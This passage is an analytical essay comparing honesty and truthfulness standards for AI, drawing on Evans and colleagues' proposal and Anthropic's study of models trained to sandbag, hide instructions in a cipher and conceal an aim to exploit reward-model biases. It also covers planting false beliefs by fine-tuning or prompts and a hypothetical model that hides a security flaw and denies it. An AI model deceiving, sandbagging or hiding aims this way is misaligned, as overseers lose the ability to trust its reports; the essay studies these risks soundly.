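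The second premise also covers systems built so that there is nothing to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes the extreme case, a table that stores an answer for every possible input. Nothing inside it would distinguish the lies from the other entries. Nobody could build such a table to replace GPT-3, because it would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a partial version is easy to build. A shop could store approved answers to its fifty most common questions and leave the rest to a language model. If one stored answer falsely states that the product passed, the customer reads a claim that the system neither believes nor disbelieves.

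### Anthropic's dishonest test models

Even a cooperative developer with full access to its models finds it hard to make them more honest and to detect their lies. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to do both with Claude models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study on Anthropic's research blog. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

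They used five settings. In two, the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers under pressure from MASK prompts or from multiple-choice questions worded to suggest that the user intended harm. For the other three, they trained models to misbehave. One did mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. Another followed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them. The third aimed to exploit the biases of programs that score AI answers, and concealed this aim when asked.

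Wang and colleagues used no labelled examples from the five settings, because methods like these matter most when people can't check the answers. Their best training method was fine-tuning on unrelated examples in which a model confessed to harmful instructions or admitted that it had just lied. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but made the least progress on the hidden aim, where fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting only 10%.

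Classifying individual statements as lies proved harder to improve. Each detector was measured by the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gets 0.5. Simply asking the model whether a transcript contained falsehoods scored 0.82 on average, and the best method scored 0.88. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity, scored 0.54.

Even with a score of 0.88, a detector could be wrong about most of the answers it flags, because lies may be rare among ordinary answers. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is a lie, and a detector catches 80% of the lies but also flags 5% of the honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 80 lies and 495 honest answers, so about six in every seven flags are wrong. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tried flagged around 5% of Claude's answers to everyday requests, although some of those answers contained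 real errors. A detector like that could help a developer choose which conversations to read, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. Developers could also use a lie detector in training, but this can produce models that pass the check without becoming honest.

Wang and colleagues also could not always be sure that their own labels were right. To test whether the password model knew that its mathematics was wrong, they had it write the user's next message. In these messages, the model admitted an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. They conclude that the model generally understood that its answers were false, and call the evidence significant but not definitive.

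So the second premise holds for contested questions, opaque designs and uncooperative developers. It is weaker when the question concerns a simple fact and the developer of a capable model opens it to inspection, since such models usually answer consistently about simple facts. Regulators could take advantage of this by requiring developers to show that their systems are honest, so that a system nobody can interpret fails automatically. Evans and colleagues like the idea of certifying only the types of system that people can identify as honest, but they worry that certification would be expensive and would restrict how developers build systems, so fewer developers would take part. Honesty alone would therefore cover too few systems, though it might still be enforceable for some.

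### Systems in which nobody disbelieves the falsehood

An honesty requirement also allows a company spokesperson to sincerely repeat what other staff know to be false. Similarly, the part of a large AI system that talks to customers may believe what it says while another part has the correct information. The system then misinforms the customer even though every part of it meets the honesty requirement.

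A shop could easily mislead customers through an honest chatbot. One program reads the test reports and writes product descriptions, and the shop keeps whichever version sells the most products. A second program chats with customers and has access only to those descriptions. If the first program learns to leave out failed tests and write "fully tested", the second will believe the claim and repeat it. Better tools for reading the second program's beliefs would only confirm that it was sincere.

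*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses an experiment with a similar setup, in which one copy of a model summarises a loan application and another copy reads the summary and decides. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and the first copy came to describe other applicants more critically. The second copy could then reject an applicant for weaknesses in the summary and sincerely give those weaknesses as its reason. The first copy may not have disbelieved anything either, because it could have learned to use harsh wording without being aware of why. The task was artificial and the data deliberately biased, so the experiment shows that such a division can arise, but not how often it does.

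A defender of honesty could answer that the assembled system is the speaker, and that it believes whatever any of its parts has on record. But a large shop's records contain both old and new reports, so on this view the system believes both that the product passed and that it failed, and it would be honest whichever it said. The defender could add that the system must rely on its best information. That requirement is sensible, but it has little to do with belief and is close to the truthfulness standard Evans and colleagues want, under which a company that built most of a system could be accountable for a falsehood that the system as a whole could clearly have avoided. Their solution depends on one company having built most of the system. If the two programs come from different firms, the false statement still violates a truthfulness standard, but somebody has to decide which firm is accountable.

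### Changing the belief instead of the statement

Strategic delusion is the most original of the three objections, because it would remain even with a perfect lie detector. If training rewards both honesty and a false statement, a system can earn both rewards only by believing the falsehood.

A small model makes the incentive clearer. Let r be the reward for a false safety claim, c the penalty for stating something the system disbelieves, q the chance that a check detects such a statement, and d the loss the false belief causes in the system's other work. The last column uses r = 10, qc = 18 and d = 2.

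| What the system believes | What it says | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The truth | 0 | 0 |
| The truth | The falsehood | r − qc | −8 |
| The falsehood | The falsehood | r − d | 8 |

Delusion has the highest payoff whenever d is smaller than both r and qc. A better lie detector raises qc, which lowers the payoff from lying but not from delusion. Checking whether statements are true penalises falsehoods whether or not the system believes them. If that check imposes an average penalty of 10 for each false claim, the payoff from delusion becomes −2 and telling the truth has the highest payoff.

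Evans and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Training could produce the false belief by accident. A developer could also induce it deliberately, then deploy the system where the belief would mislead users most while interfering least with the system's own performance. The worst case is a belief that the developer, or the system itself, can switch on for the length of a conversation.

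There is little direct evidence about delusion that arises by accident. In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues fine-tuned language models to satisfy a judge they had trained to be wrong about fruit. One model, based on GPT-3.5, contradicted whatever passage it read. It said apples had a lot of potassium when the passage said they had little, and that they weren't a good source when the passage said they had a lot. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that their models often didn't believe their falsehoods, because a model has to register what a passage says to contradict it each time. That is plausible, though the model might instead have learned that the right answer about fruit is the opposite of what the passage says.

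The same model also claimed that bananas are green. When asked to suggest a fruit to paint for a child whose favourite colour was yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, as if it believed the claim. But it chose the banana when asked for something to add a splash of yellow to a still life.

These results don't count against strategic delusion, and neither does the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which training seemed to change what the models reported more than what they believed. Neither experiment penalised statements that the model disbelieved. With c at zero, the table predicts ordinary lying, because a system that lies keeps the whole reward r and avoids the cost d. A proper test would train one group of models with a reward for a falsehood and another with the same reward plus a penalty from a good lie detector, then check whether the second group's beliefs had shifted.

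Developers can already sometimes induce false beliefs in a model on purpose. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate many documents that describe a world in which a false claim is true, and train the model on them. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Slocum and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that the technique sometimes makes the model really believe the claim and sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Those failures offer little reassurance in the shop's case, because a claim that one kettle passed one test is plausible and would conflict with almost nothing else the chatbot knows.

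A prompt may be enough to change what a model believes about itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this identity, although strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen did work. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The paper concludes that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about what it was. By contrast, after the less plausible MASK prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always brought it back to its real identity.

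If they are right, it takes only one sentence to switch a belief on or off in the way Evans and colleagues imagined. A shop that orders its chatbot to hide a failed test makes the chatbot dishonest. If the shop instead writes in the prompt that the product passed, the chatbot stays honest and customers hear the same falsehood. In the second case the shop is lying and the chatbot is only its instrument, so a rule that requires only the AI system to be honest has not been broken.

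If the rule also forbade delusion, inspectors could look for planted documents and false statements in prompts, which would deter the crudest methods. To catch the rest, they would have to check whether the system's beliefs were true, which requires knowing the truth. An honest system with true beliefs makes true statements, so a rule requiring both would amount to a truthfulness standard that also involved measuring beliefs.

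### What honesty does better

Despite these objections, there are good reasons to prefer honesty to truthfulness for some purposes. One political reason is that a test of honesty compares a statement only with what the system believes, so nobody has to decide whether the statement is true. This is a large advantage on questions of economics or religion, where a government or company that controlled the official answers could use them for propaganda.

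Requiring only honesty limits the power of an arbiter of truth but doesn't remove the need for one, because someone has to build the instrument that measures belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires a set of sentences whose truth is already settled. They note that many other properties coincide with truth on such a set, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. An instrument tuned on facts about penguins and capital cities might detect one of these properties instead. If inspectors then used it on a disputed question, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, it could report that a model was lying when the model had only departed from common opinion. Even so, an arbiter who settles facts about penguins has much less power than one who decides what an AI system may say about economics.

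A rule of honesty also permits sincere errors. A chatbot that reports a pass after reading a forged test report is saying what it believes, and few people would want to punish it. A truthfulness standard could excuse this error too, because Evans and colleagues would penalise only falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have recognised. The two rules differ more on unpopular opinions. A model with good but unusual grounds for doubting an accepted theory can say so under a rule of honesty without first persuading an evaluator. A truthfulness standard might require it to present the idea as a possibility, though Evans and colleagues want such standards to permit and encourage alternative views.

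A truthfulness standard also has to tolerate some falsehoods, and people will argue about how many. A rule of honesty can be absolute, because a system could in principle meet it fully, and a single proven lie is enough to show that a system has broken it. Developers are still a long way from full honesty. The best method in Wang and colleagues' tests achieved an average honesty rate of 65%, although those tests deliberately used cases where models lie.

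The strongest reason to require honesty concerns systems that know things their overseers don't. Suppose a model writes a program, deliberately includes a security flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find, and says that it knows of no flaw. A truthfulness standard formally forbids this false statement, but since reviewers can't find the flaw, they can show the statement is false only by detecting that the model knows about it. Wang and colleagues built their cipher setting to imitate this situation. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the model is lying about its instructions, even though the model carries them out and so clearly understands them.

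This is also why they define lies by belief. In their view, lies so defined are exactly the false statements that someone could in principle detect using only the model that made them. As a system comes to know more than the people checking it, they can find fewer of its falsehoods by looking up the facts, and they depend more on this method. The same holds for what a system says about its own reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, rejects some because of their race or gender, and gives respectable reasons for its decisions. Each reason may accurately describe the candidate, and only the model's internal workings would show that it was not why the model rejected them.

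An auditor looking for a concealed aim can also benefit from a model that is only sometimes honest, because a single confession gives the auditor something specific to investigate. Wang and colleagues used an honesty prompt and sampled four answers to each question. In every setting except the cipher, at least one of the four was honest more often than a single answer from the fine-tuned model. Models that Wang and colleagues had trained to lie also often recognised their falsehoods when asked about them separately. This suggests that consistent lying may not arise easily by default, though the researchers caution that they had not tried hard to build a consistent liar.

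### What each standard catches

Evans and colleagues expect honesty certification to be an important part of a truthfulness standard, and object only to relying on it alone. The table makes the honesty rule look better than it is, because it assumes that evaluators can look up ordinary facts and can measure the beliefs of any system that has beliefs.

| Case | Would a truthfulness standard catch it? | Would an honesty rule catch it? |
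|---|---|---|
| Training has made the chatbot believe its false safety claim | Yes | No |
| The chatbot repeats a description that another program falsified | Yes | No |
| The false claim is a stored answer that corresponds to no belief | Yes | Not if the rule needs a belief to contradict |
| A model denies knowing of a flaw that nobody else can find | Only if someone discovers what it knows | Yes |
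| A model argues a disputed economic theory that it disbelieves, because its owner profits | No, unless evaluators can judge the theory | Yes |
| A model tries to state a falsehood and happens to be right | No | Yes |
| The chatbot sells the product by listing the other tests it passed | No | No |

In the first three cases, anyone with the test report can see that the chatbot's claim is false, and studying its beliefs would only clear it of dishonesty. In the next three, checking the facts either finds nothing wrong or can't settle the matter, and the misconduct is detectable only by comparing what the model says with what it believes. A shop's customers mostly need protection from the first kind of case, while a developer deciding whether to trust a model that knows more than its reviewers has more to fear from the second.

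## What would a truthfulness standard require?

A customer who gets the failed test report can show that the chatbot's safety claim is false. To show that it was an AI lie, she would also have to find out how the shop trained the chatbot and what it would have said if a different claim had been more profitable. Few customers could do that. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Applying the rule doesn't require proof of an AI lie, although selected falsehoods worry them most. The rule also allows for honest mistakes, because even a careful system will sometimes repeat a falsehood that everyone had good reason to believe.

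### Leaving out the motive

Suppose a shop's chatbot makes 40 false claims in a month. Training it to sell produced 25 of them, 10 are careless guesses, and 5 rest on a certificate that a supplier forged. An inspector who had to prove that training selected a falsehood might manage it for two or three. Under a truthfulness standard, she would only have to ask whether a competent system could have known better. She could then act on all 35 claims that didn't depend on the forgery, including the 25 that came from training, provided that the shop's records contradict them.

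The rule doesn't cover selected falsehoods that nobody could have recognised at the time. Training a chatbot to sell a new food supplement might favour claims about its long-term effects precisely because no one can check them yet. Evaluators would have to judge such claims by whether the chatbot sounded too sure.

Evans and colleagues also considered a rule against damaging falsehoods. Enforcing it would mean tracing the effects of each statement, which is slow and expensive, and would miss harm to people who never realise a falsehood caused it. They think later, more complex standards might consider harm, honesty and whether a falsehood was motivated or random. Until then, the standard would treat a shop that profited from a false claim the same as one that was merely sloppy.

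### Narrow and broad truthfulness

Evans and colleagues propose a standard of narrow truthfulness, which concerns only what a system explicitly states. Broad truthfulness would also require a system not to mislead people with true statements, to be open about the limits of its knowledge, and to express the right degree of confidence. They start with the narrow version because it is easier to assess.

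Evaluators can check a claim against the facts without knowing anything about the listener, but whether a true statement misleads depends on who hears it. When the chatbot lists the other tests the product passed, an engineer may notice that the safety test is missing and become suspicious, while another customer concludes that the product is safe. A fair description can also make some of a customer's beliefs more accurate and others less accurate. If a chatbot says that hospitals buy a certain kettle, a customer may correctly infer that it is durable and wrongly infer that it is expensive. A rule against every false impression would forbid most short answers, so evaluators would have to decide which impressions matter to which customers.

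### Scoring a claim

Evaluators first have to decide what a statement means. In an online discussion of the proposal by Evans and colleagues, a reader complained that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had read a claim by Donald Trump about guns strictly and one by Joe Biden about coronavirus transmission loosely, although both literally ruled out any exception. Someone replied that the wording could be graded. Saying that there were very few guns would be fine, saying that there were none would be somewhat bad, and adding "whatsoever" would be worse, because it stresses that the speaker means the claim literally. Another reader objected that Biden's "cannot" was stronger still, because it means that something is impossible, not just that it didn't happen. More precise rules could reduce such disputes, but people would first have to agree on them.

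Evaluators then score the claim's accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything they know when they judge it. To estimate what an AI system could have recognised, they also get a second score from benchmark AI systems, which may use only information available when the chatbot made the claim. The claim is a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below a threshold. Evans and colleagues don't specify the threshold, so the table uses 0.3.

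| Situation when the chatbot says that the product passed | Evaluators' score | Benchmark score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop had the failed report on file | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negligent falsehood |
| The laboratory had published a pass by mistake and corrected it a month later | 0.1 | 0.8 | Excusable error |
| The records pointed to a failure, but the product had in fact passed | 0.9 | 0.2 | No falsehood |

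The chatbot was as careless in the last case as in the first, but it was lucky. A chatbot that states guesses as facts will therefore be held accountable only for the guesses that turn out wrong. This matters less if evaluators test it on hundreds of questions, because some of its guesses will then be wrong.

The benchmark systems prevent a shop from excusing a falsehood by saying that it used a cheap model. But the shop could still excuse one by withholding information from the chatbot, unless the standard also requires that the benchmark systems be given everything the shop had on file. If they are given only the chatbot's prompt, the shop can leave out the failed report and turn a negligent falsehood into an excusable error.

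The standard becomes stricter as benchmark systems improve. With the same records, a 2021 system might have given a false claim a score of 0.5 where a 2026 system gives it 0.1, so the claim would have been excusable in 2021 but negligent in 2026. However, a newer system's training data may include the laboratory's correction, which makes it hard to use that system to judge what was knowable before the correction. Evaluators would need to keep older systems to assess old claims.

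A single threshold would not suit every use. With a threshold of 0.3, a chatbot could flatly state a claim with only a 35% chance of being true, which might be acceptable for a restaurant's quietest hour but not for a drug dose. Elsewhere, Evans and colleagues suggest stricter standards for AI that helps assess the safety of nuclear weapons than for AI that teaches children foreign languages.

Scoring claims one at a time also allows a system to lead someone to an improbable conclusion. Suppose a customer will believe a product is safe if four independent claims are true, and each has a 70% chance of being true. The chatbot can state all four without falling below the threshold, but the chance that they are all true is only 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Evaluators could judge the chatbot negligent if it stated the conclusion directly.

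### How much should each falsehood count?

To compare systems, evaluators also need a way to add up falsehoods of different severity. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim the weight

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger a makes slight inaccuracies count for less. A flat falsehood has an accuracy of 0 and weighs 1 whatever the value of a. Ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 together weigh 10 × 0.1 = 1 when a = 1, as much as the flat falsehood. When a = 3, they weigh 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, or a hundredth as much.

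A draft protocol for "counting microlies", which Evans and colleagues left out of the paper, used an exponent of four because one definitely false statement seems much worse than four statements that are each 75% true. With an exponent of one, the four statements together would weigh the same as the false one. With an exponent of four, they weigh about 0.016 times as much. The exponent was a best guess from a few examples.

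This works well for exaggeration. If a shop says that a battery lasts ten hours and it lasts nine and a half, few people would want to count that as a twentieth of a lie. It works less well when accuracy measures doubt. A hundred unhedged claims, each with a 30% chance of being false, have a total weight of 100 × 0.3⁴ = 0.81. That is less than the weight of one flat falsehood, although about 30 of the claims will be false. Evaluators could avoid this by scoring doubt and exaggeration separately.

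The weight also doesn't depend on how much a falsehood earns or how much damage it does. Suppose the shop pays a $1,000 penalty for each flat falsehood. A false safety claim that brings in $50,000 would still be profitable, but a penalty large enough to deter it would also apply to a wrong opening time. Setting penalties by industry would only partly help, because the same shop makes both kinds of claim. A standard that doesn't account for damage is cheaper to apply, but its penalties will often be too high or too low.

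### Hedged claims

A system can usually reduce its risk of a negligent falsehood by sounding less certain. For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing ones that are cautious enough. A chatbot would be penalised for flatly stating that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but it could say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently.

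This is sensible when the evidence is mixed, but expressing doubt can also mislead. Suppose the chatbot has the failed report and says it isn't sure whether the product passed. A customer who knows the chatbot can see the shop's records may reason that it would have mentioned a failure, and so become more confident that the product is safe, though the chatbot hasn't claimed that it is.

If the benchmark systems estimate a 5% chance of a pass and the chatbot estimates 50%, the chatbot's estimate is much less certain than the evidence warrants. Evaluators could penalise that gap without establishing what the chatbot believes. This would enforce part of broad truthfulness, and developers could no longer assume that a more cautious statement is always safer.

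Caution in every answer creates another problem. Suppose claims that a chatbot introduces with "possibly" are true 80% of the time. Regular users will learn to read the word as "probably", and new users will be too sceptical.

### Fiction, white lies and secrets

Evans and colleagues don't want the standard to forbid useful kinds of speech that involve falsehood. Fiction is the simplest case, because a story presented as fiction isn't false in its context, but it can still affect what people believe. If a shop's chatbot writes a story about a family that uses one of its kettles safely for 20 years, readers may think better of the kettle, and a narrow standard wouldn't cover that.

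White lies are harder to excuse, since they work only if the listener takes them seriously. If a user asks about an unflattering haircut, a truthful chatbot could mention something about it that does look good, or decline to judge. The compliment is true but may leave the user with the same false impression as a white lie. Narrow truthfulness permits this kind of tact, but a strict version of broad truthfulness might not.

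An AI system can protect a secret by refusing to answer, but only if it also refuses when there is nothing to hide. Suppose an AI office assistant knows which 10 of a firm's 100 employees are looking for another job, and a manager asks about all 100 in turn. If the assistant refuses to answer only about those 10, every refusal gives one of them away. If it also refuses about 30 of the other 90, a refusal raises the chance that an employee is looking from 10% to 25%. Refusing about all 100 reveals nothing, but it also withholds the 90 harmless answers. A person might lie to protect a colleague. A truthfulness standard rules that out, so the assistant has to follow a policy, chosen before the manager asks, about when to refuse.

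Penalties for false statements could also make systems say too little. A reader of the proposal worried that a system would say little about its internal workings if any mistake might count against it. One reply in the discussion with Evans and colleagues was to set separate standards for a system's statements and for the readings of tools that inspect it. Inspectors could then learn about the system even when it declined to describe itself.

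### Using follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues hope that narrow truthfulness can also help people detect misleading truths, through a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user asks the system follow-up questions about an earlier answer, such as whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. If the earlier answer was misleading and the system replies truthfully, the reply exposes it.

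For example, a customer could ask the chatbot that listed the other tests whether the product passed the safety test. The chatbot would then have to admit the failure, refuse to answer, or give a false answer that the report disproves. Even a refusal would be useful to her, because a shop would normally be glad to confirm a pass.

The question about the safety test works well because it has a definite answer, but a customer who has never heard of the test won't ask it. She could instead ask a general question, such as whether the chatbot has misled her. Evaluators would then have to decide what counts as misleading before they could tell whether "no" is a false answer, and the narrow standard was meant to avoid that judgment.

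Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some people won't ask for more detail and that AI systems may not be able to give it. The practice could still deter misleading answers even if only a few people ask. If 1 customer in 100 asks the right question, a chatbot has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without facing it. A company that expects a heavy penalty for answering that question falsely, and lost sales for answering it truthfully, then has a reason to remove misleading answers for everyone.

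That calculation assumes that the chatbot can't tell who will ask. A chatbot with a long record of each customer might learn to mislead only the trusting ones. Removing the record would make this harder, but a well-meaning system would also be less able to foresee how a customer will misunderstand it. Amplification is therefore more promising for professional testers, who can pose as ordinary customers and ask thousands of questions, than for customers themselves.

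### Could certification make people easier to mislead?

A truthfulness standard could do harm by making people trust systems that still mislead them. Evans and colleagues recognise that people who rely on a usually truthful system may suffer more from its occasional falsehoods. The danger is greater if misleading people serves the system's goal and the standard prohibits only some ways of doing it. A chatbot trained to increase sales could no longer make the false safety claim, but it could still use selective lists, emotional appeals and strategically raised doubts. Customers who had seen the certificate would be less alert to these tactics.

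Suppose that in 100 conversations a chatbot makes a false claim in 10, misleads with true statements in 5, and is accurate and fair in the other 85. Customers believe it half the time. After certification it makes no false claims, and customers believe it 90% of the time. The table compares two cases: one where fair answers replace the false claims, and one where misleading truths replace them.

| | Customers misled | Customers correctly informed |
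|---|---|---|
| Before certification | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| After, with fair answers in place of the false claims | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| After, with misleading truths in place of the false claims | 13.5 | 76.5 |

With these numbers, certification misleads more people if more than a third of the false claims turn into misleading truths. Yet even in the worst case, 34 more customers are correctly informed and only 6 more are misled. The certificate then does net harm only if a wrong belief harms a customer more than about six times as much as a correct one helps her. That could easily be true for an unsafe product, but probably isn't for a choice between two phone cases.

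In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question session with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors, one participant raised a related worry. Uncertified systems would say so many obviously false things that people would learn to distrust them, but people would believe certified systems even when they were wrong. One respondent granted that this could happen and do harm, but was sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved because people might become complacent once it was solved. The respondent thought it was usually better to fix the falsehoods and then deal with the excessive trust.

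Another reply was that people might not learn to distrust uncertified systems. Systems that constantly state wild falsehoods aren't very useful, so companies have reason to make their systems fairly accurate on uncontroversial topics. People may also believe a text because it is witty or easy to read, or because they don't realise that an AI system wrote it. Human charlatans keep devoted followers despite saying many dubious things, and an AI system could try far more approaches than they can.

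These replies are convincing about crude falsehoods, because a standard doesn't deprive people of much protection if they wouldn't have become suspicious anyway. The replies are less convincing about a system that keeps its incentive to mislead and changes its methods. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because training for customer satisfaction increased misleading truths along with unsupported claims. But the models were free to use both, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have misled more with truths if false claims had been penalised. One could test this by training two chatbots on the same sales, penalising false claims in only one, and counting the misleading truths in both.

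A certificate could include its limits, such as "Checked for false statements, not for omissions". That label is less attractive on a shop's website than "truthful AI", but it would give customers a reason to ask about the safety test. Removing the reward for misleading people would help more, since any list of forbidden methods is likely to be incomplete.

### When evaluators know less than the system

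In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that human experts outperformed AI systems on almost all questions. Experts could then supply the evaluators' score, and AI systems were needed only to show what a machine could have recognised. That assumption is now weaker in parts of mathematics. AI systems have since solved some of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI systems run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

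Many professional mathematicians would probably struggle with the same problems, but the problems have definite answers that Epoch AI already holds, so a much weaker evaluator can mark an AI system's work. A weaker evaluator can also check much of what a chatbot tells customers, for example by reading a test report. Evaluation becomes difficult when an AI system knows more than the experts and they have no simple way to check its answer.

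A system that knows no more than its evaluators can still convince them of wrong answers if they have too little time to check. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only three minutes per answer, and training made a small model better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right. An expert with a full day would presumably have done better, but no one can spend a day on each of a million answers.

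The two-score rule also becomes more lenient as AI systems overtake experts, which is sometimes welcome. A comment on the proposal by Evans and colleagues describes a hypothetical 16th-century society that applies the standard and ends up with an AI system that recommends leeches for fever. Suppose a better-informed system said that leeches don't cure fevers. The experts of the day might score this statement at 0.1, but if the benchmark systems scored it at 0.9, the statement would not count as negligent.

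The same leniency lets through falsehoods that fool people. If a false claim persuades experts to give it 0.8, it passes even when every benchmark system gives it 0.1. Relying on the benchmark score alone would penalise true claims whenever the benchmark systems were wrong. A better response is to let experts consult AI systems before scoring. Evans and colleagues expected AI to play a growing part in evaluating other AI, and suggested that people assisted by AI systems could supervise more capable ones.

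This depends on the assisting systems making different mistakes from the system under evaluation. Suppose three of them each overlook 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, all three overlook the same claim only 0.8% of the time. If they learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages, that figure could be as high as 20%. They would also give these misconceptions high benchmark scores, so the rule would permit the errors that AI systems have in common. Using systems from competing developers would help somewhat, but those developers train on much of the same text.

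Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. A hunter-gatherer could do little with the bare claim, but more with a series of fossils and someone to explain them. Evaluators could similarly require a system to support its claims with evidence that a less capable person or program can check, such as a formal proof, a source document or a test that another laboratory can repeat. They could treat a claim without such support as unsettled, and judge it negligent if the system stated it as fact.

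## Do social norms and the laws on perjury and fraud reach AI falsehoods?

Without a truthfulness standard, a customer who hears a false safety claim has to rely on whatever already discourages people from lying. Evans and colleagues list these deterrents using the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and the physical or technical surroundings that make some actions impossible. They expected the first three to work less well when the speaker is an AI system.

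### Reputation and accomplices

A salesman caught lying may lose customers, friends and his job. An AI system may not care about its reputation, or may not run long enough to have one worth protecting. Evans and colleagues expected people to blame whoever deployed the system instead. But people may not know who deployed it, and a deployer who is identified can say, sometimes truthfully, that the falsehood was an accident.

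The market restrains lying because accomplices may expose the lie, and a firm that uses a chatbot needs fewer accomplices. Suppose each person who knows about a lie has a 1% chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain if 1,000 salesmen know, but the chance is only about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵) if the lie is known to five engineers running a chatbot.

The point about reputation is weaker for a well-known shop, which has more to lose than any one salesman. A chatbot conversation also leaves a transcript that an angry customer can post online, whereas a salesman's words usually go unrecorded. Reputation deters operators least when they can close one website and open another under a new name.

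Lessig's fourth force, architecture, could work better for AI than for people. A shop can't hire a salesman who is guaranteed to be incapable of lying, but Evans and colleagues suggest that developers might one day build AI systems that can't lie, even when the company deploying them wants them to.

### Whom do people blame?

Social sanctions also depend on whether people regard a machine's false statement as a lie. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) tested whether they do, using a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In half of the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out,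 so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

Kneer analysed the answers of 333 people. Among those who read the version in which Ken's statement was false, 92% called him a liar, whether he was a man or a robot, and they blamed the robot about as much as the man. When the statement was accidentally true, 75% still said the man had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

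These answers fit the traditional definition of lying better than the selection definition, which never counts a true statement as a lie. However, the story stated what the robot thought, so participants didn't have to decide whether it had beliefs, which is the hard question about a chatbot. Kneer also asked about blame only for Ken, so the answers can't show how people would divide blame between a robot and the hotel that installed it.

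Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people about three kinds of robot deception: misrepresenting the outside world, hiding an ability, and appearing to have an ability the robot lacked. Participants judged hiding an ability the most deceptive and approved of it least, and when asked, they often thought that others besides the robot were involved. They were more tolerant of lies about the outside world, and accepted one that spared someone pain, according to Brewer Gillham (2024) in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*. A lie that sells an unsafe product has no such excuse, so this result is weak evidence of how customers would judge the shop.

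Blaming a machine may reduce the punishment for the people behind it. In the laboratory experiment *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own performance or on that of an agent, which was another participant in one version and an algorithm in the other. A poor choice cost a third person money, and participants could punish the person who had delegated. The results suggest that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. The experiment wasn't about lying, but it supports the worry of Evans and colleagues that sanctions weaken when they have to reach someone indirectly. Customers achieve nothing by blaming the chatbot itself, because it can't lose a job or friends.

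### What the law requires of a speaker's mind

Courts can impose penalties that customers can't, but many laws against falsehood apply only to speakers in a certain state of mind. Three terms matter most, and the salesman with a test report shows the difference between them:

- He has *knowledge* if he has read the report and is aware that the product failed.
- He is *reckless* if he realises that the product may well have failed, and claims a pass anyway without opening the report.
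- He is *negligent* if the risk never occurs to him, but a reasonable salesman would have checked.

Knowledge and recklessness depend on what the salesman was aware of. Intention concerns what he was trying to achieve, such as getting the customer to believe him. Negligence compares his conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, so a court can apply it without deciding what he was thinking.

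The table simplifies four areas of law. Details vary between countries and between US states.

| Law | Must the statement be false? | Mental state | Must there be harm? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (US federal) | Yes | The witness wilfully states what he doesn't believe | No, but the statement must matter to the case | The witness |
| Fraud (civil claim) | Yes, though a misleading half-truth can count | Knowledge or recklessness, and an intention that the victim rely on the statement | Yes | The person who made it, and often the employer |
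| Negligent misrepresentation | False or misleading | Negligence | Yes | Someone who owed the listener a duty of care |
| US federal ban on deceptive practices | No, if it is likely to mislead | None | No, but the claim must be likely to affect consumers' choices | The business |

### Perjury depends on belief

The main US perjury statute, section 1621 of the federal criminal code, applies to a person who has taken an oath and wilfully states something material "which he does not believe to be true". A witness who sincerely gives false testimony is not guilty. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished perjury from false testimony that results from confusion, mistake or faulty memory.

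In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court considered a statement that was true but misleading. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath in his company's bankruptcy proceedings. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. He didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

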